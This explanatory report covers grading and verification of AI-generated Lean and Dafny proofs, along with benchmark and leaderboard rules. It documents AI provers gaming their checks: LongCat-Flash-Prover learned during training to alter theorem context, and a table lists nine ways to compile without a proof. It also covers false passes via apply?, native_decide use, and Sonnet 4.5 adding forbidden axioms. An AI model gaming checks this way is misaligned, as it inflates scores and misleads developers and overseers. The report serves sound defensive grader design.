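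Even an intact specification can be too weak. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every verified program passes the quick check, but 11.48% failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.82% on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although faulty tests or errors in translating Dafny to Rust could also contribute. VeriContest, one of the two benchmarks, has a more direct test called Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. For example, if the task is to find the largest number in a list but the postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, the postcondition would accept 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and the test would expose this weakness.

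*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which covers Dafny, Verus and Lean, describes a manual inspection of five randomly chosen successful solutions per language and data source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. These shares may be higher than in the benchmark as a whole, because weak specifications are easier to satisfy. The inspection found no cheating beyond what the benchmark's validation checks had already caught. This suggests the checks work well, but it doesn't show how often models tried to cheat, because the sample included only solutions that had passed.

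Training can teach a model to exploit weak specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained open models on Dafny tasks adapted from programming problems. The verified score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were satisfying weak specifications without writing the intended programs. Tan then removed vulnerable tasks and trained with several rounds of verifier feedback, and the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the training method both changed, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first score was false.

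The problem is worse when the model has to write the specification itself. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for a postcondition that is always true or a precondition that is always false. (If no caller can satisfy the precondition, the verifier has nothing to check.) Without this rule, an empty specification that verifies could get a higher reward than a meaningful one that fails to verify. SpecRL also gives no reward if the model adds an `assume` statement or changes the program.

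### When the running program is not the verified one

A useless program that never returns can still be proved to satisfy any postcondition, because a postcondition applies only when the method returns. Dafny normally requires a proof of termination, but an author can waive it for a method by writing `decreases *`, so a grader should forbid this too.

For Lean programming tasks, the organiser should turn on SafeVerify's `--disallow-partial` option, which bans partial definitions. The source scan for `implemented_by` and `extern` should also cover `noncomputable`, as SafeVerify's documentation on Reservoir suggests.

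Replacing a definition's compiled code through `implemented_by` or `extern` matters in a programming benchmark even if every proof passes the kernel, because users run the compiled code. In a mathematics benchmark, it matters only if the proof uses native evaluation.

`noncomputable` marks a definition that Lean can't turn into a running program. Suppose the task is to write a function that finds a factor of a composite number. A submitter could prove that a factor exists and use the axiom `Classical.choice` to pick one. The function would satisfy its specification, but nobody could run it. The axiom check wouldn't catch this, because `Classical.choice` is one of the three standard axioms. Banning the axiom would be too strict, since ordinary correctness proofs also use it. The grader should instead compile the submitted function and run it on a few inputs, after checking that nothing replaces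 its code.

Verified programs also need a separate test for speed. *AxDafny* (2026), a system in which AI agents write verified Dafny programs, solved 75 of 100 easy competition problems according to the verifier. After translation to Python, 32 of the 75 programs passed the original tests, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. On the medium problems, only 6 of 52 verified programs passed, and the rest also ran out of time or memory. No program failed because of a wrong answer, so the proofs may have ensured correct answers, but the specifications didn't limit running time. The translation to Python may also have slowed the programs down.

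### From Rust to Lean

Some developers translate ordinary programs into Lean, which produces proof terms that a kernel can recheck. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, describe a system called AEGIS that creates such tasks:

1. An AI agent writes a Rust solution to a programming problem, and the system runs the problem's tests on it.
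2. The tools Charon and Aeneas translate the Rust program into Lean.
3. Lean runs the translated program on the same inputs, and the outputs have to match. Of the 2,356 problems, 2,045 passed every step up to this point.
4. A second agent writes a theorem about the Lean program, and the system freezes the statement.
5. A separate prover has to prove the statement or its negation.

The prover can change only the proof, so it can't switch to an easier theorem. If a statement is false, the prover can legitimately refute it. On a sample of 2,000 statements, the prover EasyProver proved 52.7% within 30 minutes each. The statements are hard partly because the translation preserves details such as integer overflow and out-of-range list positions, which a proof has to rule out.

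The final decision comes from Comparator, which Ganguly and colleagues describe as compiling the file and printing its axioms. Their description leaves out the export, the comparison of statements and the replay. A grader that copies this design should run the full Comparator, because freezing the statement doesn't stop code inside the proof from running during compilation.

The proof applies to the Lean translation, so Charon, Aeneas and the Rust compiler remain in the trusted base of any claim about the Rust program. Matching outputs are good evidence that the translation is faithful, but only for the inputs the system tried.

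## What AI provers have submitted when the checks were weak

Some provers were trained by reinforcement learning against a weak grader, so each false pass made the next one more likely. General coding agents run once on a benchmark haven't trained on that grader, and a false pass affects only their score. The evidence about these two groups therefore has to be read separately.

### A prover that improved too fast

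In March 2026 the Chinese company Meituan released LongCat-Flash-Prover, an open model with 560 billion parameters. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that the model's pass rate on training problems rose sharply around the 80th step of reinforcement learning. They found that the model had learned to fool the grader.

The grader followed existing open-source evaluation code. It checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything else in the file. Provers legitimately need some of that freedom to add helper lemmas, but the model used it to change the theorem's context, which made the theorem easy or removed the need to prove it.

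The developers added a stricter check and resumed training from step 80. They then had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems:

| Checks applied | Weak grader, step 100 | Repaired grader, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The file also passes the new check | 286 | 499 |

The model trained on the weak grader solved 97.6% of the problems by the old standard, but the new check rejected 713 of the 999 proofs that standard had accepted. Comparing the target theorem had removed only four, because the model had learned to leave the theorem alone and change what surrounded it.

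The model trained on the repaired grader also produced far more proofs that passed every check. The weak grader therefore seems to have left the first model worse at proving than it could have been, as well as making its score inaccurate. There is no count for step 80, so it is unclear whether the first model got worse at writing genuine proofs or only stopped improving.

The new check still rejected 203 of the second model's 702 proofs. Some of these may use tricks the model learned before step 80, and others may be legitimate proofs that use a forbidden feature. All these figures come from one training run, so they show how far a model can go in 20 steps but not how often this happens to other developers.

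### Nine ways to compile without a proof

The new check uses a small parser that turns the problem and the submission into syntax trees and compares them. By studying the trees of files from the model that had learned to cheat, Meituan's team identified nine patterns. The last column below gives a check that should stop each one:

| Pattern | Effect | Check that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the target theorem | A trivial statement takes over the theorem's name | Comparison of the elaborated statements |
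| Ending compilation early | Lean never reaches the target theorem | A requirement that the theorem exist in the compiled output |
| Adding unproved assumptions | The proof cites a fact that nobody has proved | A list of permitted axioms |
| Adding metaprograms or syntax | Lean processes the file differently | Comparison of the elaborated statements, and a recheck in a separate process |
| Using unsafe or partial definitions | Circular reasoning gets past Lean's safety checks | A requirement that the target be an ordinary theorem that the kernel accepts |
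| Adding global variables | The theorem gains an extra, possibly contradictory, hypothesis | Comparison of the elaborated statements |
| Redefining background concepts | A familiar name gets an easier meaning | Comparison of every definition behind the statement |
| Adding local instances | A symbol gets an easier meaning | Comparison of the elaborated statements |
| Changing the problem's own definitions | The task becomes easier | Comparison of every definition behind the statement |

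The paper illustrates all nine patterns on one Putnam problem from 2025. At least two illustrations are hypothetical, because they assume a definition that the problem doesn't contain. The paper doesn't give counts for individual patterns, so it is unclear which ones account for most of the 713 rejections.

Comparator should reject all nine. Meituan's syntax check is less reliable against new tricks because its patterns come from the tricks one model happened to find.

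Native evaluation isn't among the nine. A sample proof outline in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses `native_decide` to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24, so the model's published scores, such as 97.1% on miniF2F, might be lower under a strict axiom list.

### False passes in a tree search

In an August 2026 study, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang tested a search method on three small provers without further training. The provers were Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a 7B Kimina-Prover, and the 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the prover from the `apply?` case.

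Instead of writing many separate proofs of a theorem, the method builds a tree of proof plans:

1. The model proposes four possible next steps in plain English.
2. The model rates how useful each step is, from 0 to 1.
3. For each step, the model writes several complete Lean proofs, and the grader reports what share of them pass.
4. The search adds the rating and the pass share to get the step's reward, which helps decide which branch to extend next.

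Four rounds with two proofs per step give 32 attempts at each problem, and eight proofs per step give 128. A false pass distorts this search before it affects the final score. If the model rates a step at 0.5 and one of its two proofs passes falsely, the reward rises from 0.5 to 1, which makes the search more likely to build on that step.

The grader compiled each proof and looked for `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that had passed, for all three models and four benchmarks. They found proofs that depended on `sorryAx` in only one combination, DeepSeek's model on the 659 problems of PutnamBench:

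| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Removed | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Separate proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With 128 attempts, more than 40% of the apparent solutions were false under either method. For separate proofs, quadrupling the number of attempts raised the unaudited score by five problems but the audited score by only one. More attempts give a prover more chances both to find a real proof and to submit a false one that the grader accepts.

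The audit also reduced the tree search's lead at 128 attempts from 26 problems to 15. The share of false solutions was about the same for both methods (43% and 44%), so there is no clear sign that the search favoured false passes over real ones. Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search either. The PutnamBench figures come from a single run of each set-up, so differences of a few problems could be chance.

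### Why the grader missed them

The example proof that Vamshi and Yang print looks like an ordinary induction, but its hard step tries one tactic after another and ends with `apply?`, which leaves a gap. They attribute this to the bug documented for Lean 4.9.0 and write that the behaviour persists in 4.15.0, the version they used.

Their audit suggests a simpler explanation. In DeepSeek's original case, Lean produced no theorem. Here `#print axioms` found the theorem and listed `sorryAx`, so Lean had stored it with an ordinary gap. Lean users had found in 2025 that version 4.15.0 warns about such gaps. According to Vamshi and Yang, the check these proofs passed scanned the source for the word `sorry`, which doesn't appear when `apply?` leaves the gap. If that is right, a grader that checked for Lean's warning would probably have caught these proofs without an audit.

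Their audit removed a proof only if it depended on `sorryAx`, so the clean result for the other two provers does not rule out proofs that used native evaluation or another added axiom. Native evaluation is a real possibility for Kimina-Prover, because GasStationManager found it in 11 published solutions.

DeepSeek's model had no false passes on miniF2F or on two physics benchmarks. Vamshi and Yang suggest that it didn't know enough graduate physics to set up the trick. The model also had fewer chances on the physics tests, which allowed only 16 attempts per problem.

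These rates describe small provers from 2025. By July 2026, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reported solutions to 587 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. A prover that can solve most problems with valid proofs can raise its score less by exploiting a gap in the grader, but it may also be better at finding one.

### Coding agents on benchmarks

Of the 371 agent solutions that Patel ran through SafeVerify in December 2025, 39 compiled without `sorry` but failed. The failures were uneven across systems:

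| Agent and model | Compiled without `sorry` | Passed SafeVerify | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 | 31 (13%) |
| Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 | 2 (2%) |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 | 6 (13%) |

The agents may have worked on different problems, and the type of problem matters, so this comparison doesn't rank them by honesty. Patel also gave Opus 4.5 50 sampled problems from each of six datasets. The model produced 139 files that compiled, of which 21 failed SafeVerify, and 11 of those 21 were for miniF2F. Many miniF2F problems involve small calculations, which make native evaluation tempting.

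*The Three Horsemen* (Patel, 2025) includes the agent's instructions for one of the PutnamBench problems, which prohibited introducing axioms, modifying other files or changing supporting definitions. The instructions didn't mention `native_decide`, which Patel hadn't heard of before these results. An agent that used it therefore broke SafeVerify's rule without violating the instructions it was given.

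Patel reported that Sonnet 4.5 occasionally added axioms despite being told not to, which is harder to excuse. He gave no count, but the model had only six failures in the table, so there must be few of these cases. They show that an instruction in a prompt can't replace a check. It's unclear from them why the model ignored the instruction. It might have intended to deceive, lost track of a long prompt, or treated the axiom as a temporary placeholder.

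Searching the files for the word "axiom" would be a weak defense, like any text search. *FormalQualBench*, a Lean benchmark of theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams, requires Comparator for every proof, and its sample configuration permits only the three standard axioms. With that configuration, a proof that used an axiom added by the agent would fail, however the file introduced the axiom.

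### Honest work that looks like cheating

Two of the native proofs that Patel quotes show how much these failures vary. In one, the agent used `native_decide` only to prove that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. In the other, it used the compiler to solve an entire Putnam problem by counting all the suitable pairs of subsets of a set of ten numbers. Patel called the second kind egregious because contestants can't solve a problem by brute force. But the agent was open about its method, explaining in a comment above the proof that it was checking every case.

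The `apply?` proofs are also ambiguous. GasStationManager examined DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof and found that the model had used `apply?` while trying to prove a true statement, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. He described the proof as an attempt that should have failed. Jason Rute pointed out that nobody had seen the model's reasoning, and that it might have "thought" `apply?` was a legitimate step.

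Even an added axiom can be part of a legitimate method. When LongCat-Flash-Prover works on a long proof, its search program saves memory by giving it already-proved lemmas as axioms, without their proofs. A grader that inspected one of these working files would find those axioms. The finished proof has to include the lemmas' proofs, so the axiom check belongs at the end.

Asking another model to read a suspicious proof helps only a little. GasStationManager gave the faulty proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 without access to Lean, and both noticed the `apply?`. But both rejected a valid DeepSeek proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors, because they couldn't follow its chain of tactics. The test covered only two proofs, and these models are now old.

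A benchmark report should count rejected proofs by the rule they broke, such as "forbidden axiom" or "changed definition". Calling them all cheating implies intent, which neither the submitted files nor the failure rates can establish.

### Strict checks inside the training loop

Strictly checking every training attempt would take a lot of processor time. With one file per attempt, 128 attempts at each of PutnamBench's 659 problems would produce 84,352 files. At 20 seconds per file, Böving's early timing for Comparator, checking them all would take about 470 hours of processor time.

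Most attempts at hard problems don't compile, so the grader can compile each file first and send only those that compile to the strict check. If 1% compiled, the strict checks would take less than five hours. The saving shrinks as the prover improves. In Meituan's test of the repaired model, 702 of the 1,024 files passed the first two checks, so more than two thirds would have needed the strict check.

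This kind of screening is safe as long as the quick check can only reject files, and files earn no reward until they pass the strict one. Giving the reward at once and rechecking a sample later is much riskier. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, and a strict check of 5% of the passes cancels the point if the proof is false. A false proof that passes the quick check still earns 0.95 points on average. To bring that average below zero, the score for an honest failure, the penalty for getting caught would have to exceed 19 points. A penalty that large would also discourage honest proofs that the strict check might reject over a technicality.

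Sampling is still useful as an alarm. Rute proposed running strict checks on final results and also periodically during training, to find bugs in the fast checker. This works if the developers keep earlier copies of the model and go back to one after an alarm, as Meituan did. Meituan was alerted by a sudden jump in the pass rate, and might not have noticed a model that learned the same tricks slowly.

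*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures what a model learns when a weak checker replaces an exact one in training. The task, which is not in Lean, requires the model to cite reasons whose relevance an exact checker can compute. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on weakened checkers and scored every answer with the exact checker, without using that score in the reward. With one weakened checker, the model ended with a lower true score than a model trained on the exact checker in every replication, significantly so in most. A second weakened checker did more damage. The model had learned to pad its answers, which was not visible in an overall accuracy score. The result supports the direction of Meituan's finding, but the size of the effect may differ for Lean proofs.

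Developers already mix strict and simple checks. Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 in two environments. In the first, the model receives a theorem to prove or disprove and succeeds if its proof compiles. In the second, it edits files and runs commands like a programmer, and a modified version of SafeVerify checks the result. The stricter check suits the second environment because an agent with a file system has more ways to interfere. But an editable Lean file was enough for the LongCat model, so compilation alone would be a weak reward in the first environment too, unless Mistral's short description omits other checks.

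Ma and colleagues audit every submission in their Dafny training. In one of their published examples, the model recovered after the audit rejected a submission that the verifier had accepted.

GasStationManager suggested an additional alarm he called canaries. Developers would mix false theorems into the training problems, or include both a theorem and its negation. If the grader accepted a proof of a false theorem, or proofs of both a theorem and its negation, developers would know it had a fault, even without knowing what the fault was.

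Rute doubted that a model would seriously attempt an obviously false statement, so the canaries would have to look plausible. GasStationManager saw a risk that developers who discard every model a canary catches might select for models that exploit the grader only on true theorems. Developers who find a false pass should therefore repair the grader and recheck earlier proofs before they continue training.

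## What leaderboards and competitions require

A prover's developers can fix a flaw they find in their own grader and revert to an earlier copy of the model. Leaderboard readers see only a score, so they depend on the venue's rules about which checks a proof must pass and who runs them.

### Who runs the check

Some leaderboards rely on developers to evaluate their own systems. For its *CLEVER Leaderboard*, which ranks systems that write verified programs in Lean, Trishul Lab asks developers to use the lab's software and document their method. Readers then have to trust that the developer was careful as well as honest. Carelessness may be the greater risk, since DeepSeek showcased two of its faulty `apply?` proofs in its own paper.

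A developer can make a self-reported score checkable by publishing the proofs. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company's prover solved 8 of the 12 problems in the December 2025 Putnam competition before the contest ended, and the other 4 in the following days. The repository marks the late solutions with asterisks. It also gives the source, running time and token count for each proof, and a SafeVerify command for checking them. Someone who runs the command still has to compare the formal statements with the original competition problems.

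LeanEval reruns every proof itself. An entrant chooses one problem, specifies the exact version of the code to check, and identifies the model or system that wrote the proof. According to LeanEval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a solution only has to be correct and pass Comparator, so tidy code gets no extra credit. Around September 2026, LeanEval ranked Axiom's prover first, with 264 problems solved.

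Comparator can't determine who wrote a proof, so organizers still rely on entrants to report which model they used, how much human help it had and how many attempts failed.

An organiser can control the computing time and language model each entrant uses by running the provers itself. SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a 2026 contest, accepts a single Python program from each entrant instead of finished proofs, and the organiser runs it on hidden problems. Each problem gives two equations about a set with one operation. The program must decide whether the first equation implies the second for every such set and supply a Lean proof of its answer. Under the reference settings for the main track, each problem gets one hour, and every program that needs a language model uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. These limits prevent entrants from buying a better score with more computing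 power, but they also mean the contest can't show what the strongest models can do.

Vals AI's *ProofBench* ranks general-purpose language models alongside two specialised provers, Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, says they come from 100 private problems, with up to 40 turns per problem and tools for searching Mathlib and running code. The problems seem to come from the benchmark in *FormalProofBench* (2026), whose formal statements were written by experienced Lean users and then reviewed again. Private problems are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check whether the statements are right. Epoch AI says proofs are graded by whether the Lean compiler accepts them. If nothing else is checked, a pass on *ProofBench* is weaker evidence than a pass from Comparator.

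### The written rules side by side

PutnamBench has one of the best-known leaderboards in the field, but its rules are mostly administrative. The project page, *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee, Jennings and colleagues, 2024), requires a paper or preprint that describes the general method. According to a November 2024 copy of the *PutnamBench* README, entrants should also contact the organisers privately and not post proofs. Neither document names a checker or a list of permitted axioms. According to Reservoir's entry for SafeVerify, the leaderboard has used the tool for "some of the submitted solutions", so the proofs behind two scores may have passed different checks. In December 2025, Jason Rute suggested in Patel's thread that the maintainer, George Tsoukalas, try Comparator as well.

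*FormalQualBench* specifies the checker clearly but gives no procedure for submitting or disputing results. Following its instructions installs the Comparator release for Lean 4.28.0 and leaves nanoda off. That version has none of the summer 2026 kernel fixes, so anyone using this setup today should add up-to-date external kernels.

TheoremMarketplace is a bounty scheme built on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that release money when a condition is met. Reservoir lists SafeVerify as the scheme's proof checker. In a discussion of what appears to be the same scheme, Fomin (2024) confirmed that users had to trust a single machine to run Lean. He disliked this because a blockchain is meant to reduce the need for trust.

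Ramanujan Machine's *The Ramanujan Challenge* (2026) ran through July and called for proofs of formulas for mathematical constants. It gave formal proofs the highest priority, ahead of computer algebra and ordinary written proofs, and required comments on every major block of a formal proof. But the rules don't name a checker or an axiom list. They also bar treating newly written code as "a trusted external oracle", so it is unclear whether a Lean proof by native evaluation would count.

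In this table, "not stated" means that the rules described above leave the point open:

| | PutnamBench | LeanEval | FormalQualBench | SAIR contest | Ramanujan Challenge | TheoremMarketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What entrants submit | Results with a paper or preprint | An exact version of a code repository | No procedure given | A program that writes Lean proofs | A formal proof, computer algebra or a written proof | A Lean proof |
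| Who runs the check | The organisers, for at least some entries | The organiser | Whoever uses the benchmark | The organiser | The organisers | One machine, as of 2024 |
| Tool | SafeVerify for some entries | Comparator with Lean's kernel and nanoda | Comparator with Lean's kernel | Its own public judge | Not stated | SafeVerify |
| Permitted axioms | Not stated | The three standard ones | The three standard ones | Some banned | Not stated | The three standard ones, by SafeVerify's default |
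| Native evaluation | Not stated | Rejected | Rejected | Not named | Not stated | Rejected by default |
| Lean version | Not stated | 4.35.0, 4.36.0 or 4.37.0-rc1 | 4.28.0 | Pinned in the repository | Any established proof assistant | Not stated |
| How the statement is matched | Not stated | Comparator | Comparator | The judge writes the goal | Against the official text, as corrected | SafeVerify |
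| Whether proofs become public | The organisers ask entrants not to post them | After two months, unless withheld | Not stated | Not stated | Not before the deadline | Not stated |

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures isn't in the table because it is a collection of open problems, and benchmarks that draw on it set their own scoring rules. By December 2025, Rute had counted about four conjectures in the collection that AI companies had proved automatically.

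Olympiads have handled AI entries less formally. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that some AI entrants answered the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, and that Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the problems. In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, one of the coordinators who help settle the marks writes that no formal agreements or regulations governed AI participation. The organisers of the 2026 olympiad don't seem to have published rules for formal proofs either.

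### A benchmark with 19 forbidden words

In *zero-trust AI benchmark*, Hatfield (February 2026) announced a benchmark of 297 unsolved conjectures from Formal Conjectures. Its grader compiled each proof with warnings treated as errors, rejected files containing any of 19 forbidden words (including `sorry`, `admit` and `native_decide`), and printed the axioms. Hatfield could afford to test only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, on the whole set. The grader accepted one proof, of Green's Problem 24, which the model found in 178 seconds.

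These checks are reasonable when the prover is honest, but none compares the definitions the theorem depends on with the organiser's copy. Submitted code could also alter the printed list of axioms.

Adomas Baliuka pointed out that such a grader didn't justify the name "zero trust". He knew of no language model that had used these tricks to cheat on a benchmark, but he expected it to happen, especially if training gave a model direct feedback from Lean. A month later, Meituan's paper on LongCat-Flash-Prover described a model that had learned such tricks through that kind of training.

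The grader could also reject valid proofs, such as one with a forbidden word in a comment. Because it treats warnings as errors, it would reject proofs that use the old names of renamed lemmas after an upgrade to Lean 4.34.0.

Johan Commelin told Hatfield that Comparator was the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs. Hatfield had never heard of it, despite running six AI-assisted literature searches. He agreed that his first version's name wasn't justified and planned to build Comparator into the second version.

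Paul Lezeau then looked at the one success. The theorem was not Green's open problem but a trivial upper bound already in the literature, mistakenly tagged as open. Hatfield said he would withdraw the claim and drop the problem. Comparator would have accepted the proof, because the model had proved the theorem in the file. Someone should therefore read every success on a benchmark of open problems before announcing it, which takes very little time when there is one success in 297.

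The SAIR Foundation contest also has a list of nine banned words. Its judge writes the goal itself, and the submission only has to supply a term whose type is definitionally equal to that goal, so an entrant never writes the theorem's header. The judge also checks what the proof depends on. Its public test suite includes 79 files, some of which are attempts to get around the rules, while others are valid proofs that an earlier judge wrongly rejected. Four more tests check that a malformed problem from the organiser never counts against a contestant. But the description of the judge doesn't mention exporting or replaying the proof, so the judge may still rely on the process that compiled the submission.

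### Proofs that arrive without a challenge file

Many AI-written proofs appear online with no organiser and no trusted statement of the theorem. Vergo (2025) proposed a standard layout for them in *TAIL* (Template for AI-generated Lean proofs). The layout separates the main theorem and its definitions from the proof, and a program checks that a project follows it. A strict mode forbids new definitions, and a looser one allows them.

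Rute liked the separation because a referee would only have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. He also thought it was more realistic than SafeVerify and Comparator, which assume that the statement comes from an independent trusted party. But he objected to the program's checks, which relied partly on banned keywords. He could think of several ways to make the program accept a false proof, and he expected banning more keywords wouldn't stop them.

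He also worried that the template put all definitions in one place, so a referee checking an honest proof would have to read even those that only the proof used. A proof that constructs a complicated counterexample might have dozens of these. Vergo replied that the checks were mostly responses to unwanted things he had seen a language model do. He proposed keeping the layout and leaving the soundness checks to established tools such as Comparator or SafeVerify.

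That division seems right. A template can show a referee what to read, but it can't make the author's statement trustworthy.

Public checking services, such as Comparator Live and Axiom's AXLE, let readers check proofs without installing Lean. AXLE accepts a statement and a proof through a web page or from another program. By default it replaces the proof's imports with its own standard set, and it stops any ordinary request after 15 minutes. It also bans a command that gives a file access to another file's private declarations. But Axiom warns that `verify_proof` isn't enough on its own for untrusted code.

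Both services check the statement that the user pastes in, which is why Comparator Live passed Karazoupis's misstated Goldbach conjecture. A venue should therefore never accept a link or screenshot from such a service in place of running the check itself with its own challenge file.

Entrants can still use public tools to find technical problems before they submit. LeanEval provides a local test that runs Comparator with both kernels, and the SAIR contest publishes the judge it uses for the official evaluation. Entrants who have already seen why a submission was rejected are less likely to dispute the final result.

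### Publishing proofs and withholding them

Publishing a proof lets other people recheck it with newer kernels and see how the prover got its answer. Claude solved one Putnam problem by counting every case, which Patel called egregious. Without the published proof, that solution would look like any other success on a leaderboard that permitted native evaluation.

A published proof can end up in the training data of later models. Tsoukalas (2024) gave this as the reason PutnamBench came without proofs. If proofs are not published, the organisers can still keep the submitted files and recheck them, but readers have to trust the organisers' result.

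LeanEval publishes each proof under a free licence two calendar months after accepting it. Entrants who submit from a private repository can keep the proof private, and the leaderboard then marks the solution as withheld. They can release it later, but they can't reverse a decision to release.

Entrants can withhold their proofs without giving a reason. A company may not want rivals to train on its proofs or work out how its prover operates, which is legitimate. LeanEval can still investigate because it keeps an encrypted copy of every submission, even rejected ones.

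Once a proof is public, a later prover might copy it from its training data or a web search, and Comparator would accept it. A leaderboard should therefore show whether a problem already had a public proof when each entrant solved it.

The Ramanujan Challenge handled secrecy differently. Its website lists each submission's time and hash, a short string computed from the file. Nobody can recover the file from the hash, but any change to the file would produce a different hash. If two people later claim the same proof, the list can show who submitted it first without exposing either proof before the deadline. The last entry arrived almost three minutes after the 23:59 deadline, and the rules don't cover late submissions.

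### Faulty statements and disproofs

Provers now find many of the errors in benchmarks. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's prover solved all 672 of PutnamBench's Lean problems by August 25, 2026. It also found that 28 formal statements, about 4%, didn't match the English originals. The company checked the proposed corrections by hand, and the PutnamBench team accepted all of them. In an earlier announcement, Logical Intelligence said the team had verified its counterexamples to 15 of the formal statements.

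An entrant who proposes a correction to a problem's formal statement does useful work, but also benefits if the new statement is easy to prove. The organiser should decide on the correction by comparing it with the original problem, before looking at the entrant's proof, and then announce it to everyone.

Correcting a problem also affects old results. If the faulty version was too easy, earlier solutions no longer count, which is why Tsoukalas lowered DeepSeek's score. If it was impossible, earlier failures aren't evidence against the provers. Logical Intelligence excludes spending before a correction from its reported costs for that problem. That is fair to its prover, but cost comparisons are fair only if rivals can also exclude such spending.

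LeanEval gives each statement a revision number, and its server looks up the current revision itself, so an entrant can't choose an older, easier version. The Ramanujan Challenge judged everything against the corrected official statement, but its rules didn't cover entrants who had correctly proved the version with the error. Prize organizers should decide in advance how to treat such entrants.

A venue also has to decide how to score a disproof. In the SAIR contest, a disproof is an ordinary answer. Suppose a program has to show that the equation x ◇ x = x doesn't imply x ◇ y = y ◇ x. It can take the set {0, 1} and define x ◇ y as x. The first equation then holds, but the second fails because 0 ◇ 1 is 0 and 1 ◇ 0 is 1. The judge accepts a counterexample like this if Lean can verify it.

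In most other benchmarks every problem is supposed to be provable, so a disproof reveals a mistake in the statement. AXLE's `verify_proof` can test a submission as a disproof too. This takes some care if the problem asks for an answer:

```
def answer : Nat := sorry

theorem main : answer * answer = 2 := by sorry
```

It isn't enough to show that 1 is a wrong answer. The disproof has to establish that no natural number works:

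```
theorem main : ∀ answer : Nat, ¬ (answer * answer = 2)
```

A leaderboard could count disproofs separately from proofs. Disproofs take skill, and entrants who get no credit for them have less reason to report faulty statements.

### Attempts and computing costs

Two provers can solve the same number of problems at very different cost. According to Logical Intelligence, Aleph had failed on 172 PutnamBench problems in a run limited to $100 per problem. In December 2025, it retried them with a limit of $300 and solved 137. In January, the company raised the limit to $1,000 for the remaining 35, and Aleph solved 31. The company had the separate runs and their limits noted on the leaderboard.

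The perfect score in August cost $49,713.80, or about $74 per problem. In December 2025, Patel estimated that a full PutnamBench run with an ordinary coding agent would cost $500 to $1,000, with roughly a one in three chance of success on each problem. Models changed a lot between these dates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money, but it shows that a score means little unless the budget is known.

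The number of attempts can mislead too. Logical Intelligence started Aleph once per problem in each run, but on one problem Aleph called Lean 37,061 times. Reporting this as one attempt would be accurate in a narrow sense. Cost and the number of Lean calls are more informative because they are harder to redefine.

Problem selection can also favour or penalise a prover. LeanEval's organisers usually dropped a candidate problem if Harmonic's Aristotle could solve it in a single query. They acknowledge that this puts Aristotle at a disadvantage on the leaderboard. Without that disclosure, readers would probably underestimate Aristotle.

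### When the checker was wrong

In their security policy, LeanEval's maintainers ask anyone who finds a way to get credit for an unproved theorem to email them instead of posting it publicly. This gives them time to repair the grader before other entrants copy the trick. But neither the policy nor the submission page covers what happens to results the grader has already accepted.

LeanEval's *lean eval leaderboard* describes its records of solved problems as "sticky", which suggests that a solve stays on the board once recorded. This makes sense when an old proof breaks only because an upgrade renamed a lemma, but the record should be removed if a repaired kernel rejects the proof as unsound. LeanEval can tell these cases apart because it keeps the submitted source, the exact versions and a history of results.

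Kim Morrison asked Fomin to add a bounty for a proof of `False` to his bounty scheme, so that people could start pointing out the weaknesses in his checker, and he did. If anyone collects it, the organiser knows that the checker is broken. The reward has to be large enough, because someone who can prove `False` can also claim every other bounty, and a small reward would attract mainly honest people.

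### Minimum rules for a leaderboard

For a leaderboard without prize money, these rules would prevent most of the failures that have occurred so far:

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Publish the statements, or have outside experts review them if they are private | Nobody notices an impossible or trivial problem |
| Give each statement a revision number and pin the software | Entrants prove different theorems under the same name |
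| Rerun every proof from source with Comparator, the three standard axioms, Lean's kernel and a current nanoda | A developer's weaker grader decides the score |
| Build each submission in a sandbox, on a fresh copy of the project | One entrant changes the challenge file or another entrant's result |
| Require the model's name, human help, cost and number of runs | A larger budget looks like a better prover |
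| Correct faulty statements for everyone and recheck old entries | Early entrants keep credit for an error |
| Keep all submitted source files, including withheld ones | Nobody can recheck results after a kernel bug |
| Have a person read any claimed solution to an open problem | A mislabelled exercise becomes a mathematical discovery |

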